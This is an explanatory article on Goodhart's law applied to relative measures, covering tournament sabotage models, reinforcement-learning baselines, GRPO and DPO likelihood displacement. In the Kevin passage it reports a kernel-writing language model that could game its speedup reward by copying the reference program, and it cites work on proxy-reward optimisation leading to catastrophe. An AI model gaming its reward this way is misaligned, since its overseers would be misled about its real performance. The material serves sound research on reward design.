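# Goodhart failures when optimising relative rather than absolute measures

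## What relative measures are and how Goodhart's law applies to them

A relative measure scores something by comparing it with something else: a firm's profit with its rivals' profit, a pupil's marks with those of the rest of the class, or a program's speed with that of a reference program. Suppose a company owns two shops and pays the manager of one according to how far her sales exceed the other shop's. She can widen the gap by selling more or by making the other shop sell less, for instance by luring away its best assistant and giving him nothing to do. Her pay rises either way, but reducing the other shop's sales harms the company.

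Economists who study contests, evolutionary game theorists, AI researchers and moral philosophers have each described versions of this problem in their own terms, but it has no founding text. The closest it has to a common name is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions.

### Absolute and relative measures

An absolute measure depends only on the level of the thing measured. If a shop sells 100 units a week, its absolute score is 100 however many units other shops sell. A relative measure depends on how that level compares with a reference value, called the baseline. The baseline may be a past level, a predicted level, a fixed standard or what would have happened otherwise. If it comes from the results of other people, firms or systems, they are called the comparison group.

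Most relative measures take one of four forms. If x is the first shop's sales and b is the second's, these are the difference (x − b), the ratio (x / b), the share (x / (x + b)) and the rank, which is the first shop's place when the shops are ordered by sales.

| | First shop | Second shop | Total | Difference | Ratio | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 1.25 | 56% | 1st |
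| First shop sells 10 more | 110 | 80 | 190 | 30 | 1.38 | 58% | 1st |
| Second shop sells 10 fewer | 100 | 70 | 170 | 30 | 1.43 | 59% | 1st |
| Both sell less | 90 | 50 | 140 | 40 | 1.80 | 64% | 1st |

The difference is 30 whether the first shop gains ten sales or the second loses ten. The ratio and the share are worse in this respect for whichever shop is ahead, because a sale lost by its rival improves its result more than a sale it gains itself. For small changes, a sale lost by the second shop moves either measure x / b times as far as a sale gained by the first. Rank changes only when one shop overtakes the other.

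The source of the baseline matters as much as the arithmetic. The company could compare the manager with other managers, which economists call relative performance evaluation. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020) defines this as benchmarking one agent's performance against that of a reference group. The company could instead compare her with her own past and pay for growth over last year, or compare her sales with what the shop would have sold without her, which has to be estimated because nobody observes it. A target that the company sets once and never revises is a limiting case, because the score has the form of a comparison but only the manager's own sales can change it.

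### Why people use relative measures

If a flood closes the street for a week, both shops lose sales and neither manager is to blame. The gap between the shops' sales is a fairer guide to the managers' work than either total. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out when this holds. In their model, a worker's measured output includes one error shared by everyone doing the same work and another specific to that worker. The common error might come from a biased supervisor, a counting device that runs fast, or a real change in conditions across the firm. Pay based on a worker's own output includes both errors, so the relevant variance is the common variance plus the individual variance. Comparing two workers removes the common error but adds the second worker's individual error, so the variance is twice the individual variance.

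Comparison therefore reduces noise only when shared luck varies more than private luck. If shared luck has a variance of 9 and private luck a variance of 4, switching from separate pay to comparison cuts the noise variance from 13 to 8. If the variance of shared luck is only 1, the switch raises the noise variance from 5 to 8.

Boards of directors seem to judge chief executives partly by relative performance. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1989) found that chief executives' pay revisions and their chances of keeping the job rose with their own firm's performance and fell with that of the industry and the market, other things being equal.

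*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) showed that, in its model, relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information, and competition has no value in itself. Lazear and Rosen's results are consistent with this. For workers who are indifferent to risk, a contest against a rival, a contest against a fixed standard and payment by output can all induce the same, efficient investment in skill. The reason to use comparison is then that the other party's results reveal something about shared conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues add that those results must be informative and that the agent must be unable to manipulate them.

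Comparisons also help where nobody has a good scale. To rank two workers, an employer needs only to know which did better, and Lazear and Rosen suggest that this is why firms typically pay salesmen by output and let executives, whose output is hard to observe, compete for promotion. Evaluators of AI language models have a similar difficulty, since it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends pairwise comparisons over absolute scores for ranking models and sets out the Elo system, which comes from chess. Under Elo, the expected score of model A against model B is

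1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. The price of doing without a scale is that a decline which leaves every model's chances against the others unchanged leaves no trace in the ratings.

Comparison can also isolate what one agent caused. When a team shares a single reward, an idle member receives as much as a useful one. AI researchers address this with the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received had the agent not acted. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested it on eight simulated firefighting agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). The simulator could replay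 a moment of the fire with the same random events but without one agent's intervention, and the agent's reward was the burning its intervention had prevented. An agent that merely duplicated a teammate's treatment of the same cells received no reward. Teams trained with the difference reward ended with a burn score (a capped average of burning time over the map, where lower is better) of 20.9%, against 26.6% for teams trained on a shared reward, and they did better in all eight pairs of runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same subtraction to collaborating AI agents, partly to discourage free-riding.

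Subtracting a baseline is harmless here because the agent's choice of action does not change the amount subtracted. As *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes, any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's. But the baseline is hard to determine. Someone has to decide what "not acting" means and, without a simulator that can replay events, estimate what would have happened. Moghaddasi checked four learned estimators against replay. They predicted the team's overall results well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replay measured.

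### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, stated his law in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. He wrote that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000), who traced the law's wordings, quotes a reference work's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank restrains the kinds of money it counts, business can move into other kinds.

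The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. In her example, which involves comparing students, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

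Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a more exact definition. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They describe four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. The shop with the best month probably had a good manager and a good month.
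- Extremal: the relationship fails outside the range in which people observed it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its top readings no longer track storm damage.
- Causal: whoever steers by the proxy changes the relationship by intervening. An energy planner builds windmills where a model predicts strong wind, and enough windmills slow the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims acts on the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

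El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They model the measure as the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the highest scores fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, that correlation turns negative, so higher scores in this range tend to go with worse outcomes.

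The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable AI agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe, unless specifying that reward takes an astronomical amount of information. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the status quo.

### How the mechanisms bear on comparisons

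All four mechanisms can affect a relative measure. If the company wants high sales from the first shop but measures the gap, the second shop's sales add error to the measure, which behaves like ordinary noise as long as nobody can influence those sales. If the company picks its best managers from a hundred streets by the size of the gap, it will pick some who merely had weak neighbours, which is the regressional effect. The extremal effect appears in ratios with a tiny baseline. For example, a shop that goes from one sale to five has quintupled its sales but still sells very little. Both effects also occur with absolute measures.

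A comparison adds a second quantity that somebody can act on, so the scored party's influence over the baseline is important. Manheim and Garrabrant do not treat relative measures separately, but their "normal cobra effect" closely fits the shop manager's case. In this effect, an agent with an incentive to raise a metric changes a cause of it that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, in her case the second shop's sales.

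Head office can produce the causal version without any scheming by the manager. Suppose it notices that well-run shops tend to lead their neighbours, and tries to create leads by moving the best staff from one shop to the other. The leads grow but no longer indicate good management. Perfectly accurate sales figures for both shops would not help, because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, causal effects require neither uncertainty nor a wrong model. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) calculates exactly how far agents change their behaviour when they know how their reports will be scored, and classes the change as causal Goodhart.

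When a manager can influence the baseline, an assumption behind the milder results on noise also no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. If a manager neglects her own customers to hurt the other shop, the two are no longer independent, because her own sales are low just when the comparison makes her look best. If she couldn't affect the other shop, she could only try to sell more.

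Relative measures fail in three main ways. First, the scored party may harm the comparison group, which economists call sabotage when it also has a downside for the one who does it. Second, she may move the baseline without hurting any rival. For example, a manager whose company compares her with last year can hold back sales in December to make next year's growth look better, or argue for a low forecast and then beat it. Third, the score may rise while the absolute level falls, even without manipulation. If a new supermarket takes customers from both shops and the second loses more of them, the first manager's results may look like the last row of the table, where her difference, ratio and share are the best she has had but the company has lost more than a fifth of its sales.

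## When subtracting a baseline changes what gets optimised

The manager in the two-shop example can gain from hurting the other shop only because her actions change the number that the company subtracts from her sales. A little algebra gives a condition under which a comparison is safe, and a limit on the loss when that condition fails.

### The independence condition and the bound

Let V(a) be the absolute result of taking action a, B(a) the baseline and S(a) the score:

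S(a) = V(a) − B(a)

If B is the same whatever the agent does, it cancels when she compares two actions a and c, so S(a) − S(c) = V(a) − V(c). The score therefore ranks her actions in the same order as the absolute measure, and both have the same best action. A baseline that is far too high or too low changes what she earns, and perhaps whether she takes the job, but gives her no reason to act differently once she has taken it. If the baseline is random and she maximises her average score, her best action is still the same as long as the average baseline is the same under every action.

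Now let B depend on the action. Call the action that maximises V a*, and the action that maximises S a′. Since a′ has the highest score, S(a′) is at least as large as S(a*), or

V(a′) − B(a′) ≥ V(a*) − B(a*)

Rearranging gives

V(a*) − V(a′) ≤ B(a*) − B(a′)

The left side is the absolute performance that an employer gives up by rewarding the score. The right side is how much lower the baseline is under a′ than under a*. The loss in V therefore cannot exceed how far the agent can move the baseline. If the manager can take at most five sales a week from the other shop, paying her by the gap reduces her own shop's sales by at most five a week. Greater skill at maximising the score raises this limit only if it lets her move the baseline further.

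Subtracting a baseline leaves a person's best action unchanged if she cannot affect the baseline, and sometimes even if she can. Suppose a company scores a shop manager on her shop's sales minus the average sales of ten shops, including her own, and she cannot affect the other nine. Each sale she makes raises the average by a tenth of a sale, so her score is nine tenths of her own sales minus a number she cannot change. Her reward for each sale is smaller, but her best action is the same.

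The bound covers only V, so it leaves out the harm to whoever supplies the baseline. If the manager could turn customers away from the other shop with no effort, her own sales would not suffer, and the left side of the bound would be zero however many sales the other shop lost. A company that cares about the total, V + B, has to add the fall in the baseline, B(a*) − B(a′), to both sides. The total can then be lower under a′ than under a* by up to twice that fall.

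### Work against obstruction

Two producers each make 50 units a week. One of them has ten spare hours. She can spend them working, which raises her output by 10 units, or obstructing her rival, which lowers his by 20.

| Use of the ten hours | Her output | His output | Total | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work | 60 | 50 | 110 | 10 | 1.20 |
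| Obstruction | 50 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 1.67 |

She produces more by working than by obstructing, but obstructing scores better on both the difference and the ratio. If she obstructs, her own output is 10 below its best level, within the bound's limit of 20, and total output is 80 instead of 110, a shortfall of 30 that is within the limit of 40.

Suppose instead that ten hours of obstruction cost the rival only 5. Work now always increases the difference more than obstruction does, by 10 rather than 5, however much the rival makes. Under the ratio, the better choice depends on how much he makes. Against a rival who makes 50, work gives 60/50 = 1.20 and obstruction gives 50/45 = 1.11. Against a rival who makes 20, work gives 60/20 = 3.00 and obstruction gives 50/15 = 3.33. The two ratios are equal when he makes 30.

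More generally, let x be her output, g the gain from work, b the rival's output and d the damage from obstruction. Obstruction gives the higher ratio when

d / b > g / (x + g)

A weak rival is therefore a tempting target under a ratio, and also under a share, which puts her options in the same order.

If all outputs are positive, the argument used for the difference also gives a bound for the ratio, V(a*) / V(a′) ≤ B(a*) / B(a′). Her proportional loss therefore cannot exceed her proportional influence over the baseline. In the first version of the example, the left side is 1.20 and the right side is 1.67.

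### Scores that mislead even when the baseline is fixed

Rewarding rank can also lower performance, but for a different reason. When an employer pays a prize for beating the baseline, the agent maximises the probability that V exceeds B, regardless of the margin. Suppose a rival's output is fixed at 70, and the agent can choose a steady method that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5 or an erratic one that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If outputs follow a normal distribution, the steady method beats 70 about 2% of the time and the erratic method about 16% of the time. An agent who wants the prize therefore picks the erratic method and makes 10 units less on average. Rewarding the difference or the ratio would have favoured the steady method.

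The chance that a normally distributed outcome beats a fixed baseline b is Φ((m − b) / s), where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. More variance raises this chance when the mean is below the baseline and lowers it when the mean is above. The same producer would choose the steady method against a rival who makes 40. Contest theorists have worked out how competitors choose their risks when they all face this incentive.

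Ratios are safe with a fixed baseline as long as there is only one task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used one to train a language model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scored zero and a correct one scored

0.3 + (reference program's running time) / (kernel's running time)

The model could not change the reference time, so on any one task a correct kernel could score more only by running faster. But the model could still cheat on the other part of the fraction, the kernel's time. Baronio and colleagues report that it could trick the test by copying the reference program. A copy runs at the reference's speed, so without a check it would score about 1.3, whereas the untrained model's kernels had an average speedup of 0.08, counting failures as zero. The team added strict rules to catch such tricks.

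With several tasks, fixed baselines act as weights. Suppose one reference program takes 1 millisecond and another takes 100. Cutting the first to 0.5 milliseconds gives a speedup of 2. Cutting the second to 90 saves twenty times as much time but gives a speedup of only 1.11. A model that maximises its average speedup may therefore concentrate on the short task.

### Baselines in reinforcement learning

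Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that actions that earn rewards become more likely. For a language model, an action can be a whole answer or a single token, the word or piece of a word produced at each step. In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the trainer samples an answer, scores it, and changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely, in proportion to the score. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE optimises the average probability of answering correctly.

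Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. If every reward lies between 100 and 101, training on the raw scores strongly reinforces whatever the model happened to say. Subtracting 100.5 leaves only how far each reward is above or below the baseline, which is the informative part.

The subtraction does not change the average direction of training if the baseline ignores the action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the proof. Write π(a) for the probability of action a and ∇ for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase with respect to the parameters. The expected contribution of a baseline b is

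b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. As an example, suppose a model gives answer A one time in five and answer B otherwise, and one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the balance. Reinforcing A with a reward of b pushes the parameter up by 0.8b, and reinforcing B pushes it down by 0.2b. The average push is 0.2 × 0.8b − 0.8 × 0.2b = 0. The baseline may depend on the question and on everything the model has written so far, as long as it does not depend on the next token.

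### GRPO: subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the model's own answers. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it is not strictly independent of the action, just as a manager's own shop can count towards the average. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other answers, multiplied by a constant. In a group of eight, the advantage is 7/8 of what it would be using the mean of the other seven, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for the difference.

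When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and some trainers discard the group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this distorts the credit given to answers in the remaining groups. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, any remaining group of eight has a mean of at least 1/8, so a correct answer is compared with a baseline that is much too high. Dividing by the spread does not remove this bias. The direction of training on each question is still right on average, because the discarded groups contributed nothing, but replacing them with fresh ones gives extra weight to questions on which mixed groups are rare.

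Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as √((k/N)(1 − k/N)) when rewards are 0 or 1 and k of N answers are correct.

| Correct answers in a group of eight | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer before division | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
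| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

The single wrong answer in the last row gets −2.65. Some of this pattern is legitimate, since a rare success deserves more credit than a common one even before division. The division multiplies the advantages by about 3 in the lopsided groups and by 2 in the evenly split one, so hard and easy questions gain weight relative to those the model solves half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the questions solved half the time as the prompts that carry the real information.

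Davis and Recht worked out that, for large groups, GRPO maximises something close to the average over questions of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the chance of answering a question correctly. The slope of this function, which is the weight given to each question, is 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same weight and concludes that the bias towards hard and easy questions follows from the objective itself.

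This can lead training to lower the average success rate. For example, a change to the model might raise its success on one question from 1% to 2% and lower it on another from 50% to 47%. The arcsine score rises by about 0.083 on the first question and falls by 0.060 on the second, so GRPO's objective improves while the average success rate drops by a percentage point. Such trade-offs arise only when the model cannot answer every question correctly. Davis and Recht point out that a model flexible enough to do so has the same optimum under any increasing function of p. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate, but expect the best choice to vary with the task.

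For uncertain events, dividing by the spread can also move the optimum for a single question. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO makes models overconfident when they forecast the probability of a random outcome. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and the trainer scores a group of similar forecasts against one outcome. If the event happens, the higher forecasts get positive advantages; if it does not, the lower ones do. An ordinary scoring rule keeps the model near 90% because it penalises a confident forecast severely when the rare outcome occurs. Dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward updates about equally large, and the upward ones are nine times as frequent, so the forecast drifts towards certainty.

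Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division and called the resulting method Dr. GRPO. They also removed a division by the length of each answer, which had made the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter and maintained accuracy. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, it does not measure how much harm the reweighting of questions does.

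### DPO and a margin with two movable ends

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the loss that the trainer minimises. For a question x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, it is

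loss = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The expression inside σ is the margin, and the loss falls whenever the margin grows.

The reference probabilities never change, so subtracting their logarithms is harmless. The rejected answer's probability is a baseline of another kind, because the same parameters determine it and the preferred answer's probability. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −10, and β is 0.1:

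| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Only the preferred answer rises | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.37 |

In the second row the model has become about seven times less likely to give the preferred answer, yet the loss is as low as in the third row, where the preferred answer has become nearly 3,000 times more likely. The bound does not prevent this because a log-probability has no lower limit, which lets the model move the baseline without limit.

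The loss allows this outcome but doesn't require it. If the model could adjust each answer's score separately, a training step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's. Real models compute both scores from shared parameters, so lowering the rejected answer's score can also lower the preferred answer's.

### Experiments on likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

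Their simplest experiment used three models with between one and eight billion parameters. Each prompt asked the model to say, in a single token, whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of ordinary training on the preferred tokens, the researchers applied DPO to one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The preferred token's probability fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In other cases the change was harmless, as when Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", shifted from "Yes" to variants of the same word.

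Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or long answers. None of these is necessary, because displacement also occurs in an experiment with one prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the model's last layer, where each token has a vector and scores highly when that vector aligns with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the difference may point towards a token with a quite different meaning.

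For longer answers they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let h⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and h⁻ the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

where ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ is the inner product of the two sums and ‖h⁺‖ is the length of the first. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking by CHES score. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers lost, and pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict the effect.

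The most worrying result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues tried to make two models that already refused most dangerous requests refuse more. They had the model generate two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and in those cases training had to favour one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall. Both models are small by current standards, and Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

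The effect also appears in GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, applied a single GRPO update, measured the change in the probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model for the next question. Some correct answers barely became more likely, and others became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the probability of the correct ones typically rose much more. The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format, so penalising them also penalised reasoning that the correct answers shared. This is compatible with the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the proof concerns the average over all the answers the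 model might give, and individual correct answers can still become less likely.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools over several steps. It finds that the effect is worse when the model already assigned a low probability to the wrong answers, and when wrong answers resemble correct ones.

### Proposed fixes and recent results

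One remedy is to choose the training pairs more carefully. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again, so this remedy discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods. It tries to learn from pairs that are too similar for ordinary training by looking for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Because these are two separate requirements rather than a single margin, a fall in the likelihood of both answers no longer counts as progress.

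Others add a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's probability, so that training uses an absolute measure alongside the relative one. In the refusal experiments, this prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) examined what happens when such a term works as intended, training a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on 549 pairs about company filings. The preferred answers kept roughly their original probability, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. As measured in the training run, the probability of each rejected token fell by a factor of about 1.2 million.

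Yuan then tested three tasks. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing fell by 0.55 percentage points, which was small enough that he counted it as no change. Accuracy at writing commands for a software tool fell by 3.52 points, and accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. The pairs contained no examples of sorting, and the preferred answers were wordy, whereas sorting requires a short label. Holding the preferred answer steady therefore did not protect abilities that neither the preferred nor the rejected answers covered. Yuan did not run a comparison without the extra term, so he could not say which part of the loss caused the damage.

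Other remedies weaken the push against the rejected answer. Pipano and colleagues start from the penalty that is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point. If training multiplies an answer's probability by t, DPO's penalty depends on t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e (about 0.37) rather than at t = 1. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. If some other answer earns at least as high a reward, the best solution to that problem cuts both training answers to 37% of their original probability or less. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1 and in effect penalises an answer more strongly as its probability falls.

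They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, making four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, against 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 then judged summaries from each trained model against those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
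|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the collapse but never did much better than the untrained model, and it still made preferred answers somewhat less likely. After a single pass, DPO was slightly ahead on standard benchmarks too. SquaredPO's main benefit seems to be protection against training for too long.

*ACPO* (2026) reduces the gradient from the rejected answer in models that handle both images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward (its gain in log-probability over the starting model, times β) rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. The preferred answer was still more likely than at the start, but it contributed only about 2 of the 27-point margin. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar rise and decline, and proves that the preferred answer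 can lose probability when the two answers are alike. For GRPO, Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lowered the probability of correct answers, and results on mathematics tests improved for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Removing all penalties on wrong answers lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO.

It is less clear that new loss functions make models better overall. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO five times each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than the original. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.76% with a spread of 2.27 points, so the comparison could have missed small gains. On the model Mistral-7B, a correction in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.26,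 the result of a run that had gone badly wrong, to 36.44. The correction changed the averages of two other methods, which already scored about 36, by 0.01 or less.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also gives evidence that the gap in quality between two answers is useful to learn from. It built 21 sets of training pairs with answers of varying quality, and the average gap between preferred and rejected answers strongly predicted the trained model's performance. Training on pairs from a weak model with 3 billion parameters matched the performance of Tülu 3, an established training recipe. Once the gap was large enough, widening it further made almost no difference.

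## Contests that reward rank: sabotage and excessive risk

When an employer promotes whichever of two workers produces more, each worker has to beat the other's output and can also affect it. Economists model this as a contest, in which people spend effort or money to win a prize and cannot recover it if they lose. According to the survey *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), the first models that let contestants harm one another were in *The Trouble with Tournaments* (Dye, 1984) and *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989).

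Sabotage means harming a rival in order to win, unlike spite, in which people give something up to harm others without any material gain. In the 1890s, for example, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who sold nothing and instead followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop, persuading customers to cancel their orders.

### The tournament model

In the model of Lazear and Rosen, two workers compete for a fixed prize, and the margin of victory does not matter. Each chooses an effort e, and luck, ε, adds to or subtracts from the result. With sabotage, each worker also chooses an amount s by which to lower the other's output:

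y₁ = e₁ − s₂ + ε₁
y₂ = e₂ − s₁ + ε₂

The first worker wins if y₁ is larger than y₂, which means

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > ε₂ − ε₁

Effort and sabotage enter her side of this inequality in the same way, so a unit of either improves her chances equally. Let W be the prize spread, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive, and let G(x) be the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than x. If effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs ks²/2, her expected payoff is

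loser's pay + W × G(e₁ + s₁ − e₂ − s₂) − e₁²/2 − k s₁²/2

The constant k is the cost of sabotage relative to effort, and it can include the trouble of hiding the act and the risk of punishment. She increases each activity until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If the workers are alike, they make the same choices, and the expression inside G is zero. Writing g for the slope of G at zero (the density of the difference in luck), the two conditions are gW = e and gW = ks. Therefore

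e = gW
s = gW / k
average net output of each worker = e − s = gW(1 − 1/k)

The term g measures how much one more unit of output raises a worker's chance of beating an equal rival. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units, g is about 0.028, so an extra unit raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. A prize spread W of about 35 then makes gW equal to 1.

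| Cost of sabotage (k) | gW | Effort | Sabotage | Net output of each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

When sabotage costs twice as much as effort, doubling the prize doubles output. When it costs half as much, each worker destroys more than the other produces, so output is negative and a larger prize lowers it further. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, obtained the same result for "hawks", aggressive workers for whom sabotage costs less than effort. They attributed the negative output to the simple form of the production function.

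Effort is the same in the first and third rows, so an employer who watches only effort would notice no difference. The sabotage does not help the workers either, because each still wins half the time and, in the third row, bears a cost of 1 for sabotage on top of 0.5 for effort.

The model also gives the best size of prize. If a unit of output is worth 1 and k is above 1, output minus costs is greatest when gW = (k − 1)/(k + 1). This is a third when k = 2, compared with 1 when there is no sabotage. If k is 1 or less, the employer does best to offer no prize. Lazear used this reasoning to conclude that some compression of pay is efficient among workers whose rewards depend on comparisons.

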